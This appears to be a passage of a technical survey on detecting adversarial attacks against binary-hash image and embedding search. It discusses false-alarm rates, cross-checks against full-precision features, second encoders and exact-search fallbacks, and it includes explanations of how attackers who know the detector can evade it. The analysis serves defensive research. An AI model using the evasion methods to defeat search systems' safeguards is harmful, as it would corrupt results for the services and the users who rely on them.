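| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.9% | 9.0% | 50% | 91% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about detecting computer break-ins and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Benchmarks can hide this problem, because in a test set with equal numbers of attacks and honest queries, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

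Xiao and colleagues report how well UMCD detects attacks at false-alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. A busy search service would need to know how many attacks it catches at a rate of 0.1% or less. Measuring that takes many honest queries, since even 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms at 0.1%.

### Unusual but honest queries

The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest queries people send. If someone submits a photograph of an object that isn't in the collection, and the network gives it a code unrelated to any class, its distance from each class has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4, just like the reversed code in the derivation. The distance test then gives the same result for this honest query as for an attacked photograph of a husky. In practice, a network probably gives an unfamiliar animal a code fairly close to that of a familiar one, so the distances of honest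 and attacked queries should overlap only partially.

UMCD's thresholds come from images in the same kind of labelled collection that the networks trained on. A public service would receive more screenshots, drawings and photographs of unfamiliar things, so UMCD's false-alarm rate there could be well above 5% with the same thresholds.

The other two tests are likely to make errors on different images. A photograph of a very typical husky may produce outputs close to ±1, so the quantisation test may reject some of the clearest unaltered photographs. The denoising test probably makes more errors on images whose meaning depends on fine detail, such as small print.

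When a query fails the distance test, the system can report that it found no close match. That is the right answer for an unusual photograph, and it stops an attacked one from returning wrong results. When a query fails one of the other tests, the system could run a slower check, such as a comparison with the full-precision features, before rejecting it.

### Detectors published since

No detector published since UMCD appears to be designed for altered queries in hash-code search, although the attacks have changed. Huang and Shen's diffusion-based attack combines removing noise from the image with adding adversarial changes, and they credit this combination for the attack's unusual robustness. If its altered images also withstand blurring, the denoising test would catch fewer of them, but this needs an experiment.

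Recent work on classifiers has focused on stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. This works because a black-box attacker who learns from a system's answers has to send many similar versions of one image. *AdvQDet* (2024) finds that most such attacks start with a clean image, then a noisy version, then the first adversarial version, so a detector can often detect the attack within the first few queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) tests its detector on several attacks running at once, whose queries are harder to separate.

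Honest users also send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that Blacklight, an established detector based on image similarity, flags every sequence of highly similar queries. The paper's method adds a second phase to filter out honest sequences. In its test, it had no false alarms and caught about as many attacks as Blacklight. It relies partly on a classifier's output probabilities, so a search system would need a substitute.

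Stateful detection would complement UMCD, which judges each query separately. Stateful detection does not protect against an attacker who has the model's weights or a good enough substitute, because that attacker can prepare the image offline and submit it once.

Two other methods address related problems. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) uses hashes that let a server check whether a submitted image is a slightly altered copy of one it already holds. This works only for copies, so it wouldn't help with a new photograph of a husky. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) looks for planted items instead of altered queries, by flagging stored items that appear in the top results of an unusually large share of searches.

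## When does checking the results against the original features expose the attack?

A search system that keeps full-precision features can compare the query's features with those of the items its hash code retrieved. If a husky photograph returns teapots, its embedding may still be far from theirs. This check should work well against attacks that exploit the rounding step, but it can fail when the attack also moves the embedding, as attacks on pixels usually do.

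### The check step by step

1. Search by code and take a shortlist.
2. Fetch the full-precision features of the shortlisted items.
3. Calculate the cosine between each item's features and the query's unrounded embedding, and average the ten highest.
4. If the average is above a threshold, return the items in order of cosine.
5. If it is below the threshold, reject the query or run an exact search, which compares the query with every item in the collection at full precision.

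The defender sets the threshold using the scores of ordinary queries. If 1% of those scores fall below a certain value, using that value as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

Large systems that re-rank a shortlist already do most of these steps, often with features at eight or more bits per dimension, as Lenhardt, Dobos and Vecchiato note in *RSLM* (2026). They need to add only the threshold and the fallback.

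Checking results against the original features can expose the attack only if those features contain information that the binary code lacks. A deep hashing network's K outputs are a poor choice because training pushes them towards ±1. At those values, their cosine similarity is 1 − 2D/K, where D is the Hamming distance, so it adds no information. An earlier layer of the network or a separate embedding would work better.

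The server also needs a genuine embedding of the query. If it receives both an embedding and a code from outside, it can recompute the code from the embedding and reject any mismatch, without needing a threshold. In Hua and Xiao's private search system, only the user's device holds the embedding. The device could run the check to protect an honest user, but a dishonest user could skip it.

### Why re-ranking is not enough

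Re-ranking recovers most of the accuracy normally lost to rounding. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) tested 33 text-embedding models on 551 search tasks. Searching by binary code alone lowered NDCG@10 by an average of 6.50 points out of 100. Rescoring the first 100 results with the original embeddings reduced the loss to 0.93 points. The collections averaged fewer than 6,000 documents, so 100 results covered nearly 2% of an average collection. The same shortlist would probably miss more in a collection of millions.

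A re-ranker can't return an item that isn't on its shortlist. In a separate test of re-ranking models, Tateno used shortlists of 100 documents that combined keyword and embedding search. These shortlists contained 86.6% of the relevant documents on average, so even a perfect re-ranker would have missed the rest. The test also added a relevant document to any shortlist that had none, which makes the comparison of re-rankers fair but removes the failure that an attacker tries to cause.

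A longer shortlist helps less than one might expect. For the earlier 1,024-bit example, the table shows how many of a million unrelated items rank ahead of the true neighbour as the attacker changes the embedding more. The figures are calculated from the same Gaussian assumptions as before.

| Length of the change | Distance to the neighbour | Unrelated items ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 436 | 1 |
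| 0.38 | 464 | 1,400 |
| 0.40 | 480 | 23,000 |
| 0.45 | 512 | 500,000 |

An attacker needs a change only about 9% longer to push the neighbour off a shortlist of a thousand items than to push it off a shortlist of one.

### When the code has moved but the embedding has not

In the last row of the table, the search by code returns unrelated items whose cosine with the altered embedding is only about 0.06. The true neighbour has a cosine of about 0.72 but is missing from the shortlist. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the query. An exact search would then put the neighbour first, because the highest cosine among a million unrelated items is only about 0.15.

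The exact search also distinguishes between two cases that UMCD, the detector from the previous section, cannot separate with its distance test. If the exact search finds a much closer item, the code search missed it. If it finds nothing closer, the collection has no good match, and the query may be an unaltered photograph of something unusual.

The check helps most when codes are short. With the earlier 64-bit codes, Hamming distance can't distinguish the true neighbour from the closest of a million unrelated items. At full precision, the true neighbour has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, while the unrelated item's cosine is close to 0.

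The fallback to exact search fails if the change is large enough. By the earlier calculation, defeating exact search takes a change almost three times as long as defeating the code search does, or over five times as long if the attacker knows the neighbour. Exact search still gives the right answer when a change is long enough to defeat the code search but too short to defeat exact search.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to avoid triggering the exact search by moving the query's embedding close enough to a wrong item to pass the threshold. If the wrong item is at right angles to the query, reaching a cosine of 0.4 takes a change of length 0.4. Choosing the closest of a million unrelated items, which starts at a cosine of 0.15, lowers this to 0.26. For an attacker who knows the neighbour, the check therefore at least doubles the necessary change, from 0.13 to 0.26. Averaging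 ten results makes the attack harder, because all ten then have to be fairly close to the altered query.

The check can also miss a harmful attack. Suppose the attacker wants to hide one particular husky in a collection of a thousand. The search can return ten other huskies, all close to the query, and the average cosine will be high. The average covers only the returned items, so it can be high even when a better match is missing.

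All of these figures for altered embeddings are calculated. No published experiment appears to have tested the check against an attack on hash codes.

### When the embedding has moved too

An attacker who changes an image's pixels usually changes its embedding a lot. *U-Turn* (Zheng, Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attacks full-precision image search directly, altering the query so that its features move towards the opposite of their original direction. If the attack succeeded completely, a true match with a cosine of 0.8 would end up at −0.8. On five collections, it removed true matches from the top ranks, and it also worked on models whose weights the attacker didn't know.

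Switching to exact search over the same features would do little against such an attack. In Li and colleagues' image-attribution experiments, an attack on a normally trained network made even exact search miss the right image almost every time.

Whether the check at least flags the attack depends on where the embedding ends up. A targeted attack moves the husky's embedding among the teapots' embeddings. The code search then returns teapots whose features are close to the query's, so the average cosine similarity is high and the query passes the check. An exact search would also return teapots.

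An untargeted attack may move the embedding into a region with no stored items nearby. Even the closest results then have low cosine similarity to the query, so the check can detect the attack even though the attacked network computed all the features.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, provide the closest measurement. Person re-identification means finding photographs of the same person taken by different cameras. The networks in this study rank images by full-precision features, with no binary codes. The detector, MEAAD, takes the first 15 results from several networks and measures three things:

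- the cosine between the query and each result
- the cosines among the results
- how often the networks return the same images

A small neural network, trained on both normal and attacked queries, then classifies the query as an attack or not. The table shows the percentage of queries it classified correctly on Market1501, a collection of photographs from six cameras, when half of the queries were attacks.

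| Information used | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Query–result similarity, four networks | 93.6 |
| Similarity among results, four networks | 90.9 |
| Agreement between four networks | 94.9 |
| All three measures, four networks | 98.5 |
| Both similarity measures, attacked network only | 95.2 |
| All three measures, three other networks | 94.2 |

The attacked network's own features alone gave 95.2% accuracy. The attack was untargeted, and altered queries were generally less similar to their results than unaltered queries were. Their results also resembled one another less. This is consistent with the attack having pushed the embedding away from the right person without bringing it close to anyone else.

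The detector also worked on attacks that were not in its training set. When the researchers trained it on one of four standard attacks and tested it on all four, its accuracy was between 93.7% and 97.4%. But a simple threshold on the average cosine is less flexible than a detector trained on examples of attacks, so it may do worse. An accuracy of 95% on a balanced test set also doesn't measure how well the detector would perform at the very low false-alarm rates a busy service needs.

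Falling back to exact search helps more after the network has had adversarial training, because attacks then move the embedding less. If a check had flagged every attacked query that Li and colleagues' compressed index got wrong, exact search could have recovered about 8 percentage points for their most robust network and 48 for a less robust one. Their index used product quantisation, so the gains for sign codes could differ.

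### Attackers who aim at the neighbours

Research on classifiers gives some idea of how well such checks work once attackers know about them. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN) tests whether a classifier's answer is consistent with its training data. At every layer of the network, it finds the training examples nearest to the input and counts how many have a different label from the predicted one. If an attack makes the network classify a picture of a husky as a teapot, the picture's nearest neighbours in the early layers may still be huskies.

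*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) also tested an attack that copies the internal features of an image from the wrong class. The attack had to match features as early as the first layer. Many of the altered images looked ambiguous, so it was unclear whether the defense had failed or the images had changed in meaning.

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) used gradient descent to find altered handwritten digits that fooled the method, and its attack was more effective than the one in the original paper. A cross-check on image search has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows the network's weights can include the cosine similarity between the query and the wrong results in the attack's objective.

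Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a more general limit. Suppose a detector and classifier together either give the right answer or raise an alarm for every change up to size ε. They can then be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer for every change up to ε/2, without any alarms:

1. Take an altered picture that is at most ε/2 from an honest one.
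2. Search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that raises no alarm. There is at least one, because the honest picture is among them.
3. Classify the picture found. It is at most ε from the honest one and raised no alarm, so the answer must be right.

The search in step 2 would take far too long to run, but the argument can still test whether a detector's claimed performance is believable. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

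The same reasoning applies to searches for images of a class. If a cross-check stopped every attack up to 8/255, it would imply a search method that withstands every attack up to 4/255. Near-perfect detection rates for undefended networks should therefore be treated with suspicion. This implication is no reason to doubt detection when the attacker changes the embedding only slightly, because exact search at full precision is already robust to such changes.

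### Using features that the attacker did not change

The check is stronger if its reference features don't come from running the attacked network on the altered picture. They could come from a trusted earlier copy instead. For example, a shop that already holds the original photograph of a product can compare the submitted version with the stored features, or search with the stored features instead. The attacker then has to alter the stored copy too. But the shop needs a way to find the right copy without relying on the attacked search, such as a product number, and a new photograph has no earlier copy.

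The other source is an independent encoder, a second network with a different design and training set. The system uses it to compare the query with the results the first network retrieved. To avoid detection, an attacker must find one altered picture that both networks place near the teapots. Merely confusing the second network is likely to expose the attack, because its embedding of the query then won't match those of the teapots.

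An attacker who doesn't have the second network's weights therefore needs a targeted attack that transfers. Xiao and Wang found that targeted attacks rarely transfer between hashing networks. But their tests required the altered image's code to come within 5 bits of its target, and a loose cosine threshold could be easier to pass. The pairs that transferred best may also be classes that already look alike, such as huskies and malamutes, which the second network might accept as matches without any attack.

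The two encoders should be as different as possible. *VEAttack* (2025) compares three attacks on systems that match images with text. The attacker alters the images using one version of CLIP, a widely used network trained on pictures and their captions. The table gives each attack's success rate, in per cent, when the altered images are used to search for their matching text. The targets are a CLIP model with a different design and ALBEF, a separately developed model.

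| Attack | Another CLIP model | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 53.3 | 22.4 |
| DRA | 64.9 | 27.8 |
| VEAttack | 44.1 | 16.6 |

All three attacks were more than twice as successful against the related model. ALBEF was also vulnerable, and VEAttack's success rate against it rose to 35.4% when the attacker made the images with an adversarially trained version of CLIP. These figures probably overstate the risk to a cross-check, because the attacks only have to spoil the match between an image and its text, while a cross-check fails only if the second encoder accepts the particular wrong results.

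An adversarially trained second encoder would give partial protection. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested patterns that each work on many images and many CLIP models. Two adversarially trained models resisted patterns limited by the L-infinity norm, the kind used in their training, but remained vulnerable to L2 changes and visible patches.

Some evidence from other tasks supports comparing models. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a network that draws boxes around objects with one that outlines them. The two agreed much more on clean images than on attacked ones. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP to detect attacks on other models, and reports that even small attacks shift CLIP's own embedding by a measurable amount. An attack can therefore disturb a second encoder's embedding of the query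 too. This doesn't hurt detection if the shift lowers the query's similarity to the wrong results, but ordinary noise in a poor photograph might also shift the embedding and cause false alarms.

The MEAAD study also tested attackers who had every network's weights and knew about the detector. In one test, they added the detector's three measures to their objective, which lowered the detector's accuracy by 3.5%. In another, they tried to make all the networks retrieve the same wrong person. This worked for only 211 of 3,368 queries (about 6%), and MEAAD detected 88.6% of those. About 24 queries (0.7%) fooled every network and escaped detection.

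This is the best measured evidence that several encoders are hard to fool at the same time, but it is from 2021, and newer attacks may do better. The second attack was also designed to fool the networks but not the trained detector, so an attack designed to fool both would be a harder test.

### When honest queries fail the check

Rankings by code and by full-precision features can differ substantially even without an attack. Hua and Xiao measured how many of the ten best documents at full precision also appeared on the shortlist from their 128-bit codes. The table compares this overlap with search quality (NDCG@10, out of 100).

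| Collection | Full-precision top ten on the shortlist | NDCG, full precision | NDCG, codes and re-ranking | Median shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 93% | 53.6 | 52.5 | 1,952 |
| DBpedia | 83% | 40.0 | 38.7 | 1,207 |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 26.0 | 25.4 | 382 |
| Webis-Touché | 95% | 26.9 | 25.5 | 385 |

On Climate-FEVER, the shortlist missed a third of the full-precision top ten, but the final score dropped by only 0.6 points. Hua and Xiao point out that the full-precision top ten is not a list of correct answers. The codes often find other documents that are just as relevant.

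Rejecting a query whenever the two lists differ would therefore block a large share of honest queries, and it would require a full exact search each time. Checking the results' average cosine similarity to the query should cause fewer false alarms, because replacing one good document with another hardly changes that average. Hua and Xiao don't report those cosines, so we can't calculate this check's false-alarm rate from their data.

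*Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* (2026) separates two reasons why a binary search misses the nearest item. One is the noise that rounding adds to every score, and the other is the margin between the nearest item and its competitors at full precision. When this margin is small, even a little noise can change the order, but the wrong item is then almost as close as the right one and should pass the check. A query that isn't under attack is more likely to fail the check when its one good match scores far higher than everything else and rounding pushes that match off the shortlist. An exact search is useful in that case too, since it finds the missing item.

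Hua and Xiao's method of choosing a search radius could also set the threshold. They tested each possible radius on a sample of 100 labelled queries and chose the smallest that kept search quality above a target and returned at least ten documents for every query. They repeated this with five samples and used the median. A sample of 100 is far too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But with a radius chosen this way, an unaltered query should rarely return fewer than ten documents, so a nearly empty shortlist could serve as a second warning sign and also trigger an exact search.

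When a search returns no items, the cross-check has nothing to compare. The attack by Kapralov and colleagues causes this by learning which bits an index reads. An exact scan would find the item near the query because it has no hidden random choices for the attacker to learn, but a second approximate index might miss it.

One threshold may not suit every kind of query. Some classes are more tightly clustered than others, so a cosine of 0.5 could be normal for one and suspicious for another. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes an earlier detector that measures an input's distance from the centre of each class in units of that class's spread, which its developers found more effective than plain distance. A search system could do something similar if its items have labels or form clear clusters.

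### Storage and delay

The check needs the full-precision features, and storing them uses up some of the memory that binary codes save. In Hugging Face's example of 250 million items, features stored at eight bits per number would take about 238 gigabytes, compared with 30 for the codes. A system can keep the features on disk because it reads only those of shortlisted items, unless it falls back to exact search.

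Eight bits per coordinate are precise enough for this check. In the Gaussian example, rounding each coordinate to one of 256 levels typically changes a cosine by less than 0.001, far less than the gap between 0.06 and 0.72.

*Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) tested ordinary search with the rescoring features stored in 8 bits per number instead of 16. These features took up most of the system's memory, and on three collections the change reduced memory use by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. At the same search settings, speed stayed within 2% and accuracy dropped by a median of 0.25 to 0.49 points. The drop was 1.1 points on a fourth collection, LAION, where the queries differ in kind from the stored items.

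Comparing the query with a shortlist takes very little time. In Hua and Xiao's system, the user's device scores all the candidates in microseconds, although it first has to download up to 3 megabytes of embeddings for a median query. Adding a second encoder requires more computation because the system must run both encoders on the query. It must also either store a second set of features or run the second encoder on the results.

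Falling back to exact search is the slowest step. Hugging Face found binary search about 25 times as fast as full-precision search on average, and *REIS* (2025) cites speed-ups of up to 40 times. The next table shows how much the average time per query rises when some honest queries trigger the fallback. It uses the factor of 25 and the timings from Hua and Xiao's encrypted search over a million documents, where searching by code takes 0.48 seconds and searching by eight-bit embeddings takes 562 seconds.

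| Honest queries sent to exact search | Ordinary search | Encrypted search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 times | 59 times |
| 1% | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| 0.1% | 1.03 times | 2.2 times |

An ordinary service could tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%, while an encrypted one would have to reject suspicious queries or ask the user to try again. Falling back to exact search also gives an attacker a way to overload the service, since a picture of random noise may fail the check and trigger an exact search. The service would need to limit how many of these searches each user can trigger.

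A fallback that takes less computation is to compare the query's original features with those of a random sample of the collection. If the query is a husky and the collection holds 1,000 huskies, a 1% sample contains about ten, which would reveal that the code search had missed closer items. This wouldn't work for finding one particular photograph, because the sample would contain it only 1% of the time. Another option is a faster approximate index over the full-precision features. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes earlier work that searched the features of over a billion images this way, but such an index may have its own weaknesses.

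### How to test the check directly

A direct test would hash one collection of about a million images in two ways, by taking the signs of a general-purpose embedding and by using a deep hashing network. Each system would also store its own full-precision features and those of a second encoder trained on different data.

The researchers would first send at least 10,000 honest queries through both systems, including screenshots, poor photographs and objects that aren't in the collection. They would use the results to set the thresholds and estimate the false-alarm rates, then check those rates on a separate set of honest queries.

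The attacks would include direct changes to the embedding and changes to pixels, with pixel budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. At each budget, the researchers would test untargeted and targeted attacks by people with four levels of knowledge:

- the hashing network's weights only
- the weights and the cross-check
- the weights and the cross-check, with a substitute for the second encoder
- the weights of both encoders and the cross-check

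For every attacked query, the researchers would record whether a true neighbour reached the shortlist, whether each version of the check raised an alarm, and whether exact search recovered the neighbour. Counting alarms alone would be misleading, because an alarm is less useful if the fallback to exact search returns the same wrong items. The researchers should also run UMCD's distance test on the same queries to see whether full-precision features improve detection over Hamming distances alone.

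The most informative result would be the share of failed code searches that exact search repairs at each pixel budget. If rounding causes most of the damage at small budgets, this share should start high and fall as the embedding moves further. If this share is low even at 0.5/255, pixel attacks move the embedding too far for a check on the same features to repair the search, and the defense would have to rely mainly on the second encoder.
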